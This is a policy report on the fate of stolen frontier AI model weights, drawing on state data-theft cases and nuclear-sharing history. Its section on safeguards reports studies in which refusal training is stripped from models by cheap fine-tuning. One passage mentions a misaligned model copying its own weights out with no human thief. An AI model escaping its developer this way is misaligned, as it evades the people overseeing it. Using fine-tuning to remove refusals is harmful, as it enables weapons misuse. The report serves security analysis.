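# What happens to stolen AI model weights after the first theft

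## Model weights, their possible thieves and what can happen after a theft

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. They encode almost all of the model's abilities, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without the developer's involvement. The leading AI companies keep the weights of their best models secret, and security researchers have worked out in some detail what it would take to stop a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or a disloyal employee from stealing them. After a theft, the weights might stay in one government's data centre for years or appear on a public download site within a week, and the harm depends a good deal on which of these happens.

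### What a copy gives its holder

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report that later work in the field builds on, the American research organisation RAND defines weights as all the parameters that a model learns from its training data. It defines a frontier model as one that matched or exceeded the most advanced models at the time it was made. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

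A thief who has the weights avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations into which the weights fit, and the thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. Running a model to answer requests is called serving, or inference, and RAND put its cost in 2024 at under half a cent for about 750 words. Newer models can use far more computing per answer, so that figure is a poor guide to what a thief would pay now.

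The stolen file does not include the training data, the code or most of the know-how. Dave Banerjee argues in the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights alone would teach a rival little about how to build the next model. He adds that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the trade secrets too. This seems right, and it makes the limits of the file less reassuring. Still, a thief with only the file has one model as it was on the day it was copied, while the developer goes on to train another.

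### Why the safeguards come off

Customers of a closed model don't have access to its weights. They send requests to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back answers. Because every request goes through these computers, the developer keeps a good deal of control. Zhang (2026) lists the developer's options in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*: update the safety filters, watch how people use the model, cut off a user, or shut the whole system down. These controls are not part of the weights file, so a thief who copies the file does not get the filters, and the developer cannot shut down a copy running on someone else's computers.

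Other safeguards are inside the model. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a weapon, and a stolen copy still has these refusals. But they are stored in the weights, so fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, can undo them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several experiments on this. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken the refusals. These models are fairly old, but according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were still enough.

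That paper also points out that keeping weights secret does not fully protect a model, because researchers have stripped safeguards from closed models too, through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. But a company selling such a service can notice the abuse and stop it, which nobody can do for a copy on someone else's hardware.

Models designed to survive tampering have held up somewhat better. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data prevented malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. OpenAI used some techniques of this sort on gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025, and reported that maliciously fine-tuned versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. But these are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so OpenAI knew that strangers would tamper with them.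 A company that expects to keep its weights behind filters has less reason to remove dangerous knowledge beforehand, so a stolen closed model may well be easier to misuse than an open one of equal ability. Bengio and colleagues also say that stolen weights would carry the risks of open ones, potentially without any of the mitigations.

### Who the thieves might be

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and each class can do whatever the classes below it can. From lowest to highest, they are amateurs; professional hackers who take whatever target is easy; crime syndicates and insiders; the ordinary operations of the leading state services; and the few operations to which the strongest services give top priority. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the highest class, and that the necessary defences might take about five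 years to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five classes and extends RAND's framework from weights to trade secrets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for buildings and hardware meant to withstand the highest class.

The classes rank attackers by what they can take. That is not much help in guessing what they would do with it. RAND's middle class alone includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, who might want, respectively, a payment, a scandal and a weapon. Of all the possible thieves, states worry the experts most. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 specialists to rank what the field should work on, deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first for importance. (Some of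 the authors work for companies that sell AI security, though the ranking came from the specialists.)

### Five things that can follow

In this report, the first thief is the state, group or person that copies the weights from the developer, and a later holder is anyone who gets a copy from the first thief, directly or through others. Five things can happen after the theft. The first thief can keep the file to itself and use it in secret. It can share copies with allies, or with contractors and militias that act on its behalf. It can sell copies. It can publish the weights by putting them where anyone can copy them. Or it can lose control of the file because a rival intelligence service breaks in, an employee takes a copy, or somebody leaves a server unsecured.

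A thief chooses whether to guard, share, sell or publish stolen weights, so understanding what it wants and fears can help a lot in predicting what it will do. But it can also lose the weights unintentionally. This could happen even to a government with every reason to keep them to itself, and how likely it is depends on the quality of the government's security, which its intentions do not determine. So even proof that a state would want to guard the weights would not fully settle what happens to them.

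One outcome can also lead to another. A state might guard a model for two years and then give it to an ally, which then has the same five possibilities, but its own motives and security. The first thief may extract promises from the ally but has no sure way to enforce them. It also cannot take the model back, because a holder that claims to have deleted its file cannot easily prove that no other copy exists. The number of holders therefore tends to rise, and it falls only if some of them actually delete the file or lose interest because a better model is available.

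This process ends with publication. Once strangers have downloaded the weights from public servers, there is nobody left to bargain with. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still take a model down, which is a real obstacle to casual users, but motivated people can get it from someone who saved or reposted it. They add that the developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. RAND concludes that securing particular copies no longer has any value once a model is public. A state can still publish a file after guarding it for years, but it cannot undo the publication.

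### Why the second step matters separately

If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model and guards it, the model has one more holder. This could be very bad, because the service can use the model for surveillance or weapons research and can study its copy for weaknesses that also affect the version the developer still sells. But the new holder is a government, and governments have long experience of threatening, sanctioning and negotiating with one another. That government also has its own interests to protect, including keeping the model away from its enemies.

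If the same service publishes the file, it still has its own copy, so everything in the previous paragraph still applies. Anyone with suitable hardware can now have a copy too, including people no government can identify or deter. Researchers and defenders also get access, which is a large benefit with ordinary open-weight models but probably a smaller one with a stolen model, because law-abiding companies would hesitate to run it.

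This contrast matters because publication gives weakly resourced attackers the weights without taking them away from states. Banerjee finds it less important, writing that he is not concerned about such attackers because state attackers would be worse. He is discussing who might break into a developer, and he is surely right that a state is more frightening than any single weakly resourced holder.

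A more serious doubt is how much publication would change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, and Bengio and colleagues estimate the gap at less than a year. If open developers are going to release an equally capable model next spring anyway, a thief who publishes stolen weights this autumn moves the date forward by about half a year. For a model that any customer can already rent, this may be most of the effect, though customers rent it with the filters on. The argument is weaker for models that the developer has not released. Zhang notes, for example, that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Publishing weights like those would immediately undo the precaution and cut short any time defenders had to prepare.

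### The public record

There is very little direct evidence about thefts of model weights. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, and no theft of a complete frontier model appears to have come to light since. The nearest case is an October 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms. The breach exposed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

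In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The cases involved a Meta language model in 2023 and a model by the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both companies had given copies to selected outsiders before the weights turned up online, so "leak" is a better word than "theft", and RAND's count is compatible with the finding of no confirmed theft.

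Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, has been in the news more than weight theft. It can transfer a good part of the original's abilities, but it doesn't copy the weights, so the copier ends up with a different model. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation of American models, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported.

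The shortness of this record is only weak evidence that thefts are rare. A leak onto the internet is easy to notice, but a theft by a competent state that guards the file might leave nothing for the public to see, and a developer that discovered one might have reasons to keep quiet. The known cases ended in publication, but those are the cases people would notice, so we can infer little from them about how often thieves publish.

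### Where opinions divide

Because there are so few cases, people argue mostly from the possible thieves' motives. Banerjee's list, which he says he wrote in little more than an hour, is a reasonable sample of the current discussion. He suggests that thieves might want to remove a model's safeguards and misuse it, sell it to another state, use an unreleased model to speed up their own AI research, or release a model out of ideological conviction. He also includes the possibility that a misaligned model copies itself out, in which case there may be no human thief.

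Banerjee holds that states are unlikely to publish stolen weights, because being known to have stolen a frontier model would harm them diplomatically. The contrary view is that a state that has fallen behind and does not expect to catch up could publish the weights to wipe out its rival's lead. An intermediate view is that a state would pass copies to friendly states, as has happened with nuclear technology. Banerjee's list includes this possibility only as a sale.

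The usual expectation is that criminals would look for a buyer and perhaps dump the file if none appeared. Banerjee thinks a state might pay $100 million or more, but also gives reasons to doubt it. Open-weight models are close behind, and a buyer without a large stock of chips could not compete with the developer on price. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if most of the cost of AI moves from training to serving, stolen weights lose much of their value to anybody.

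The remaining view is that someone would publish the weights on principle. Banerjee rates this as very unlikely, since activists would have to get past the security of a leading laboratory. That may be true of outsiders, but an employee with access to the weights has much less security to get past. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many other threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

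## The view that a state would keep stolen weights to itself

The simplest forecast is that a state would treat stolen weights like any other stolen secret, running the model on its own computers for its own agencies and giving nobody else a copy. The main precedent is a set of huge databases that Chinese state hackers allegedly took from American organisations. Nobody has shown that those databases reached the criminal market.

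### What secrecy is worth to the thief

A state could benefit a good deal from a stolen model without anyone else knowing. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article about Chinese espionage, mentions military uses, creating malware that evades detection, and finding zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the software's maker. It also mentions AI research, since some unreleased models automate research or produce training data.

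Several of these uses are worth less if other people have the same model. Suppose an intelligence service uses the stolen model to find a flaw in a widely used program. The flaw is useful for spying only until the maker fixes it. Anyone else with the weights can run the same search and will probably find many of the same flaws, and some of those people will report them. A state that hopes to overtake its competitors in research also gains nothing by speeding them up too.

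The developer still has the original, though, so a state that guards its stolen copy keeps an advantage over everyone except the developer and the developer's government. That advantage is worth a lot to a state with several rivals, but less to one whose only serious competitor in AI is the country it stole from.

Secrecy also helps the thief keep its access. A developer that doesn't know it has lost a model has no particular reason to look for the security hole, so the thief may be able to come back. If a developer finishes a better model every six months and the hole stays open for two years, the thief gets about four models, and publishing the first would probably prevent it from getting the other three. Banerjee similarly suggests that laboratories would tighten their security after a theft, so attackers might have only "one chance", but adds that he wouldn't be surprised if they had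 many, because security is hard. If they do have many, the thief loses less from exposure than it first seems.

A state that published stolen weights would find it hard to disguise what they were. Banerjee notes that a developer could train a model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on a suspect copy. This would show whose model it was, which is easier than showing who took it. Quietly giving the weights to an ally carries much less risk of exposure, though it adds people who might talk. The need for secrecy is therefore a strong reason not to publish the weights but only a moderate reason not to share them.

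### The shared interest in nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives states a different reason to be careful, which is fear for their own safety. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a major state can be deterred by its rivals because it has an economy and AI projects of its own to lose. Rogue actors, by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, are less predictable, and threats cannot restrain them. The sensible course, they argue, is to limit what these actors can do by keeping AI chips and dangerous model weights out of their hands.

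Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even bitter rivals share this interest, and they cite efforts to control weapons of mass destruction as evidence. For its own safety, the United States worked with the Soviet and Chinese governments to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It wants Russia to keep track of its fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, because nobody gains if that material goes missing. After the Soviet collapse, the United States paid to help secure what the Soviet state had left behind. AI should be no different, they argue, because states "have little to gain from a world in which rogue actors seize" chips or weights.

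They regard security against a superpower as implausible, because keeping out the strongest state services would take years of extreme effort and would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American laboratories depend. They instead recommend defences good enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders. They argue that publicly releasing weights that could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction "may pose a far greater threat" than theft by a rival superpower, because a release cannot be reversed and terrorists are far more likely than governments to make bioweapons. This advice depends on the view that a state would keep stolen weights to itself. If a superpower stole the weights and then passed them on or lost them, the developer's defences against terrorists would achieve little.

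A government might also worry about how its own citizens would use the model. An authoritarian state that filters what they read has reason to dislike a powerful model that answers anything and that nobody can switch off, and its domestic opponents could use the model to organise or to attack government systems. But China has allowed companies such as DeepSeek to publish the weights of very capable models, so its government evidently doesn't regard every such model in private hands as a threat. Chinese developers built those models, though, so the government may be warier of a stolen American one.

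The nonproliferation argument is persuasive about what a great power ought to want, but it has some gaps as a forecast of what a thief would do. It applies most strongly to a model that could really help a terrorist build a weapon. A state holding a model that is superb at programming but mediocre at virology would be much less afraid of the model spreading. Publishing the weights might also hurt some countries more than others, and a government that expected its rival to suffer more could decide to accept the damage to itself. The argument gives little reason to expect restraint from a small pariah state that stole the weights, since that state would be one of the rogue actors the argument is about. Finally, a state can share Hendrycks and colleagues' fears completely and still give a copy to an ally with decent security, because such an ally is not a terrorist group.

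They also propose an international agreement that would prohibit anyone from releasing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist, rather than relying on self-interest alone. Such an agreement would be less necessary if states could be trusted to guard those weights anyway.

### Four stolen databases

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, announced two thefts of data. OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* says the larger one affected 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for a background investigation, and most of the rest were their spouses or partners. The files contained Social Security numbers, employment histories and details of relatives and acquaintances. About 5.6 million included fingerprints, and some included what investigators had learned in interviews. The smaller theft took the personnel records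 of 4.2 million current and former employees.

American officials suspected China almost at once, and China denied involvement. In *US wonders*, Bridis (2015) reported for the Associated Press that investigators had watched the markets where identity thieves trade and found no trace of the stolen records there. They had also monitored foreign networks for files resembling the records and searched hackers' communications for credible mentions of the theft. That November, Richard Bejtlich of the security firm FireEye still knew of no credible report of a sale, according to Business Insurance. The US government also believed that the thieves had made several backup copies and kept some on computers with no network connection, so American hackers could not hope to find and destroy them all.

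Hackers stole records on about 78.8 million people from the health insurer Anthem. The records included names, birth dates, Social Security numbers, addresses and income data. In May 2019, prosecutors charged a Chinese national, Fujie Wang, and an unidentified accomplice, alleging that they had sent the data to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Member of Sophisticated China-Based Hacking Group Indicted for Series of Computer Intrusions* describes the two as part of a hacking group operating in China but does not allege that they worked for the Chinese state.

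Examiners working for American insurance regulators had already gone further, in findings that appear in the *Regulatory Settlement Agreement* (2016) between Anthem and the regulators. The security firm CrowdStrike, which took part in the examination, was highly confident that it knew who the attacker was. It had only medium confidence that the attacker worked for a foreign government, which the public version does not name. In CrowdStrike's experience, attacks associated with that government had not led to personal data reaching non-state actors. This is the most direct support for the guarding view in any of the four cases, though it is one firm's experience and the details behind it are not public. An Anthem spokesman told Fierce Healthcare in 2019 that there was no evidence of fraud resulting from the breach, though Anthem had an interest in that being true.

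The credit-reporting agency Equifax announced its breach in 2017. William Barr, then US attorney general, put the number of victims at nearly 150 million in his February 2020 speech *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*. The thieves took names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, at least 10 million driver's licence numbers, and the designs of Equifax's databases, which the company regarded as trade secrets. This is the only one of the four cases in which prosecutors charged named members of a foreign military. The U.S. Department of Justice said the four accused belonged to the Chinese army's 54th Research Institute.

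The evidence on whether the Equifax data was sold is slightly less clear. Fortune (2017) reported soon after the breach was announced that hackers were already offering what they said was some of the data, though it was unclear whether it was authentic. No confirmed sale seems to have followed. When prosecutors announced the charges, the FBI's deputy director had no indication that anyone had used the data, according to Brewminate (2025).

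Marriott discovered in 2018 that hackers had been inside the reservation system of its Starwood hotels for about four years. It first estimated that up to 500 million guests were affected and later lowered the figure, but confirmed that the hackers had accessed about 5.25 million unencrypted passport numbers. The system also recorded where people had travelled and with whom. People briefed on the investigation said that early signs pointed to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. investigators point to China in the Marriott data hack* (2018). None of the data had appeared by then on the forums where criminals usually sell such data. Barr later blamed China for the Marriott and OPM thefts as well, but neither has led to a public indictment.

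### How the thief used the data

Much less is public about how the stolen data were used. Barr said that thefts like these could help China develop AI tools and create "intelligence targeting packages". Ben Buchanan, a scholar at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) that such data could be especially useful for tracking American spies posted to Beijing. Experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times about Marriott said an intelligence service could use personal details to recruit or blackmail someone. These statements all describe possible uses. Press accounts citing unnamed officials have claimed that Chinese services actually used stolen data to identify American intelligence officers abroad. That would be very valuable if true, but the officials who spoke on the record did not confirm it.

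Some American intelligence officials believed the Marriott theft was meant to enrich data China had been collecting for years. This is plausible because personal databases become more useful when combined. An analyst who finds a name in the clearance files can look that person up in the hotel records and see who traveled with them. An intelligence service that already has the other databases therefore gets more from each new one than a buyer who has only that one, which is a good reason to hoard them.

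### False alarms

Several people claimed to have the OPM data or to have suffered from its sale. In June 2015, members of a criminal forum passed around a file of more than 23,000 government user accounts, and some offered it as OPM data. The security journalist Krebs (2015) traced the file to an earlier breach at Federal Prison Industries, a government corporation that sells goods made by prisoners. Motherboard looked at other offers and found little or no evidence to support them.

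A more serious report came from federal prosecutors in Virginia, who announced on 18 June 2018 that a Maryland woman had pleaded guilty to a scheme that used the identities of OPM victims to take out personal and car loans from Langley Federal Credit Union in 2015 and 2016. If the data had come from OPM, then some of it had passed from Beijing to small-time American fraudsters. Three days later the prosecutors added a clarification to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Woman Pleads Guilty to Bank Fraud Conspiracy and ID Theft* (2018), saying that many victims of the fraud had identified themselves as victims of the OPM breach, but that investigators did not yet know where the fraudsters had obtained the information.

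In July the department apologised in a letter to Senator Mark Warner for implying "a premature conclusion", CyberScoop's *DOJ regrets the error on OPM-linked fraud case* (2018) reported. The victims had employment and location in common, so their data might have come from another source. Nextgov's *DOJ Admits Error Linking ID Theft Case to OPM Breach* (2018) adds that the credit union serves mostly public-sector workers. The stolen files covered more than 20 million people, so a thief who defrauded such a credit union with data from any source would hit many OPM victims. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the data came from OPM. But the correction left the source open, so the case doesn't prove that the OPM files stayed with whoever stole them either.

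In 2019 a former US customs official pleaded guilty after falsely blaming the breach for debts she had run up herself (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019).

### How much the missing sales prove

The record of four large thefts by a state with no confirmed sales is limited evidence that states guard what they steal, because investigators partly inferred that a state was responsible from the absence of sales. Bejtlich reasoned this way about OPM. One of the people briefed on the Marriott case told the Los Angeles Times, "If it were a criminal act, people would be trying to sell it." If the data had turned up for sale, many observers would have blamed criminals, and the case might never have entered the list of state thefts. The problem is smaller for Equifax, where prosecutors named particular officers, and for Anthem, where CrowdStrike identified the attacker.

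Even with the attribution settled, we can learn almost nothing from the absence of sales in criminal markets about whether China passed the data on privately. That absence is about equally likely whether China kept every copy or gave copies to two friendly intelligence services, since those services would have no more wish to advertise than China did. CrowdStrike's statement about non-state actors doesn't rule out such a transfer either, because a friendly government is a state. Contractors who hack on a state's behalf might also keep some of the data for themselves, and a private deal between two of them would not necessarily appear on any forum that investigators watch.

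The four cases are not really independent, because they occurred within a few years of each other, American officials attribute all of them to one country, and some officials saw them as parts of a single collecting effort. They are some evidence of how a rich state with a large intelligence service behaved in the 2010s, but a poorer state, or one under heavy sanctions, might have sold what it stole.

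According to Bridis, investigators also acknowledged that citing the absence of sales as a sign of espionage might encourage Beijing to sell some of the data to implicate ordinary thieves. Nothing suggests that Beijing did so. But a state that wants to hide its role can have a reason to release some stolen material, so a desire for secrecy may not always favour guarding it.

### Where weights differ from a personnel file

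Some differences make a state more likely to guard stolen weights than stolen personal data. The most important is that a stolen model could help someone attack the thief's own banks or power grid, whereas the OPM files describe Americans and could do China almost no harm in other hands. A state that kept those files to itself therefore has more reason to do the same with a model. Weights are also easier to trace. In the Langley case, federal investigators could not determine where a set of Social Security numbers had come from, because the same numbers are in many databases. A frontier model has one developer, which could probably recognise a published copy.

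Other differences give a state less reason to keep weights to itself. A personnel file is valuable to a spy service partly because the other side doesn't know what the service has learned from it or whom it is watching. Every additional reader makes it more likely that the victim finds out and moves its people. Weights are a tool, so another government can run the same model against its own targets without revealing what the first thief does with its copy. If the two have a common enemy, the first thief also benefits from the other's work. A second user can hurt the first in some cases, such as the software flaws described above, but does it very little harm in translation, surveillance or weapons design.

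Weights also lose their value faster than fingerprints, which identify someone for life. A model that was the best in the world when it was stolen may be ordinary a year or two later, so a state might guard it closely at first and then give it up for little in return.

Getting full value from a model also takes more people than exploiting a database, which a small team of analysts can do in one secure office. A government that wants its army, spies and researchers to benefit from a model has to run it for all of them, and each new installation is another place from which it could leak. The Cipher Brief article describes a middle course, in which Chinese companies use distillation to transfer a stolen model's abilities to smaller, cheaper models. The state could then keep the original file locked up while companies sold products trained on the model's outputs to the public. Guarding the weights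 would then do more to hide the theft than to stop the model's abilities from spreading.

The database thefts are perhaps the least informative about whether a state would publish stolen weights. China had little reason to post the OPM files online. Doing so would have embarrassed the United States and caused a wave of fraud, but it would not have changed the balance of power, and China would have lost an intelligence advantage. A state might publish a frontier model to destroy a rival's lead, a motive that was absent in all four cases. China also had little reason to sell the data to criminals, since a large state does not need their money. The most relevant precedent would be a state that held something dangerous and had to decide whether to give it to an ally that badly wanted it.

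## The view that a state would share them with allies and clients

States with nuclear technology have often had to decide whether to share it with countries that badly wanted it, and between the late 1950s and the late 1990s they gave it to at least a dozen. Their reasons are probably the best available guide to whether a state would share a stolen model, although a file is much easier to give away than a uranium-enrichment plant.

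### What a thief could get for a copy

Sharing stolen weights is attractive to a state mainly because it keeps the model, whereas giving away enriched uranium would leave it with less. A copy of the model costs little more than the drive that holds it. In return, the state could ask for money or for things that are hard to steal, such as AI chips, cheap electricity, a military base or the partner's own intelligence data.

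The trade makes most sense for a government that has skilled hackers but too little computing power. Banerjee gives Russia as an example of a state with too few GPUs (the processors that run most AI models) to compete with OpenAI in selling access to a model. If such a government stole a frontier model, it could give a copy to a partner with more chips in exchange for computing time.

Giving a stolen model to another government can also be worthwhile for a state if the two have the same enemy. For example, if two intelligence services are trying to get into the networks of American defence companies, and the first gives the second a model that is good at hacking, the Americans have to deal with two capable attackers.

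Banerjee's assumption that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy stolen weights seems too narrow. A government with no hope of building a leading model may still want one without a foreign company's filters, to use for surveillance or hacking. But the thief can't charge much for a model that is only slightly better than the free open-weight ones.

Governments opposed to the United States already trade military goods with one another. Russia has used North Korean shells and Iranian-designed drones against Ukraine, and the Texas National Security Review (2025) cites arms transfers and military coordination as evidence of a strategic alignment between Russia, China and North Korea. This makes a trade in stolen models easier to imagine, but it is fairly weak evidence. Shells are used up when fired, so supplying them doesn't by itself show whether a state would hand over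 weights, which the recipient could go on using and copying without the donor's help.

### Kroenig's theory of nuclear donors

In *Exporting the Bomb*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2009) made the best-known attempt to explain such gifts. He used a new dataset to study why states give "sensitive nuclear assistance" to countries without nuclear weapons. The term covers help with designing and building a weapon, significant amounts of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, and help with plants that can produce either. It leaves out missiles, bombers, ordinary reactors and scientific exchanges.

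A book followed. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2010), a short article adapted from a talk about that book, argues that the spread of nuclear weapons hurts strong states more than weak ones. A state counts as strong here if it could invade the country that might get the bomb. Once that country has a bomb, the strong state can no longer safely invade it or credibly threaten to. The strong state may also be dragged into the new nuclear state's crises, it has to spend money and attention on watching that state, and its own offers of military protection are worth less. A state that could never have invaded suffers none of these losses, and it may gain if the new bomb restrains a more powerful rival.

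Kroenig draws three predictions from this:

- The more powerful a state is relative to the possible recipient, the less likely it is to help.
- A state is more likely to help a country with which it shares an enemy.
- A state that depends on a superpower for its security is less likely to help anyone, because superpowers oppose the spread of nuclear weapons everywhere and put pressure on their dependants.

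*Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (Good Authority, 2008) reports support for all three in data from 1951 to 2000. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to supply help, while economic motives seemed to matter little. This last result counts against the expectation that a state would sell stolen weights mainly for cash.

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), a companion article, lists 14 pairs of donor and recipient, in which six suppliers gave sensitive nuclear assistance to twelve countries. France was the donor in five pairs, China and Pakistan in three each, and the Soviet Union, Italy and Germany in one each. Suppliers also refused requests, including Egypt's to the Soviet Union in the 1960s and later to China.

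The companion article also tests whether the help worked. It uses a Cox proportional-hazards model and data on 156 countries to estimate how assistance changed the chance that a country without nuclear weapons would get them in a given year. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and other factors, Kroenig found that sensitive assistance raised that chance by 711 percent, or roughly eightfold. When he compared recipients only with similar countries that had received no help, the increase was more than 1,200 percent. The exact figures are unreliable because only nine countries acquired the bomb in the period, three of them with help. But they suggest that the donors had given away something valuable.

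Two of the three conditions favour sharing stolen weights. Neither China nor Russia relies on the United States for protection, and both have partners that regard the United States as an enemy. The first condition weighs against sharing, because the intelligence services most capable of stealing a frontier model mostly belong to powerful states, which under this theory are the least likely to share. Kroenig suggested in 2008 that China was becoming more careful about nuclear exports as its military reach grew.

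That condition may matter less for AI, though. A nuclear bomb protects its owner from invasion, which is why a strong country doesn't want to give one to a neighbour. A language model offers far less protection, so China could give one to a much weaker neighbour and still be able to threaten that neighbour, at least with current models.

### Doubts about the theory

The historian Alex Wellerstein thought the theory fitted one case exceptionally well. France gave Israel a weapon design and helped it build a plutonium plant between 1959 and 1965, when Egypt was interfering in French-ruled Algeria and an Israeli bomb was likely to make trouble for Egypt. French archives support this reading. But Wellerstein (2012) objected that the theory treats each state as a single actor with consistent aims. In a divided government, it is unclear whose strategy to study. Individual officials can also be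 strongly tempted by sums of money too small to matter to the state.

This is a serious objection, and more so for weights than for warheads. Kroenig may be right that governments don't share dangerous technology for money, but hackers, contractors and engineers would handle a stolen model, and some of them might sell it.

Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) offers a rival explanation, that nuclear technology spreads when many suppliers compete for customers. Buyers can play suppliers off against each other, and a supplier that insists on strict conditions loses the contract. The great powers can prevent this by organising the suppliers into a cartel, as the United States and the Soviet Union began to do in 1975 with the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons first did so before 1975.

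Her argument suggests that if two governments each held a stolen copy of the same AI model, a client turned away by one could go to the other. Both governments would know this, so they would have little reason to offend the client by refusing. The restraint that Kroenig expects of a powerful state might therefore last only while that state is the sole holder. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* identifies a similar pressure in the 1950s, when the two superpowers gave up secrecy and began to share nuclear technology abroad, partly to outbid each other.

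The statistics in this whole field are also open to doubt. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, point out that it is often unclear when a nuclear programme began or ended, and that researchers rarely do enough to check whether different dates would change their results. In his study of whether assistance works, Kroenig tried other dates and also removed China, Israel and Pakistan in turn, and his main result held. Still, with only 14 donor-recipient pairs, we learn more from studying a few of them closely than from running another regression.

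### The bomb that Moscow promised Beijing

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was at first reluctant to share nuclear technology with China because doing so could have eroded Soviet military superiority within the socialist bloc, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*. In 1954 he agreed to help, but only with peaceful nuclear energy. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a study based on Chinese and Russian archives, argues that he agreed because he wanted Mao Zedong's support in the power struggle after Stalin's death.

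The Soviet Union then built a research reactor in China, trained Chinese scientists and helped look for uranium. Mao intended from the start to use this help as the basis of a weapons programme. In return, according to the historian Austin Jersild in the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*, China dropped an agreement that had reserved its uranium for domestic needs and began exporting the metal to the Soviet Union.

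In June 1957 Khrushchev nearly lost his position to rivals in his own party, and Mao quickly backed him. Shen and Xia think Soviet help with weapons was Mao's reward. On 15 October 1957 the two governments signed an accord under which the Soviet Union would supply missiles and a prototype atomic bomb. Two missiles reached China in January 1958, but the Soviet Union did not send the bomb.

Relations soon got worse. In the spring of 1958 Khrushchev told China's premier, Zhou Enlai, that he planned to seek arms-control agreements with the United States and Britain. That summer China shelled Jinmen, an island off Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to fear that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons. The Soviet government formally cancelled the accord on 20 June 1959. Its last nuclear advisers had left by August 1960, and China tested its own bomb in October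 1964.

Historians disagree about the motive. Kroenig writes that the Soviet Union supplied parts for Chinese nuclear plants between 1958 and 1960 partly because it feared an American attack on China after the crisis over Taiwan. That would fit his second condition. Shen and Xia, however, think Soviet help began to decline with the same crisis, and they attribute the earlier help to Khrushchev's need to keep his job. If they are right, even a forecast based on full knowledge of a thief's enemies and allies could be wrong, because the decision might depend on a quarrel inside its leadership.

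A smaller episode in the story may be even closer to the case of stolen weights. China had got hold of an American Sidewinder missile, and the Soviet Union, which was helping China build the bomb, wanted to study it. China failed to hand it over, and Shen and Xia list this among the causes of the worsening relations between the two countries. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to assume that a state will share captured technology with an ally just because they have a common enemy.

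Khrushchev could change his mind because nuclear help comes in stages. He had sent the reactor and the teachers, but he could still withhold the bomb. Scholars disagree about how much the cancellation hurt China. Shen thinks the 1964 test would have been impossible without the earlier help. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that the Soviet Union failed to deliver some of what it had promised and was vague about the rest, so its help became a hindrance in the longer term. On either view, the withdrawal came too late to prevent a Chinese bomb. A state that changed its mind after handing over a complete set of weights would be in a worse position than Khrushchev, because it would have no part of the model left to withhold.

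### From China to Pakistan and beyond

China later became a supplier itself. Kroenig reports that between 1981 and 1986 it gave Pakistan enrichment technology, highly enriched uranium and a nuclear weapon design. The uranium was enough for two bombs, according to Carnegie (2010), the published summary of a discussion between Kroenig and David Albright, author of a book on the illicit nuclear trade. Kroenig argues that China did this because it was worried about Indian power and wanted a stronger Pakistan on India's other side.

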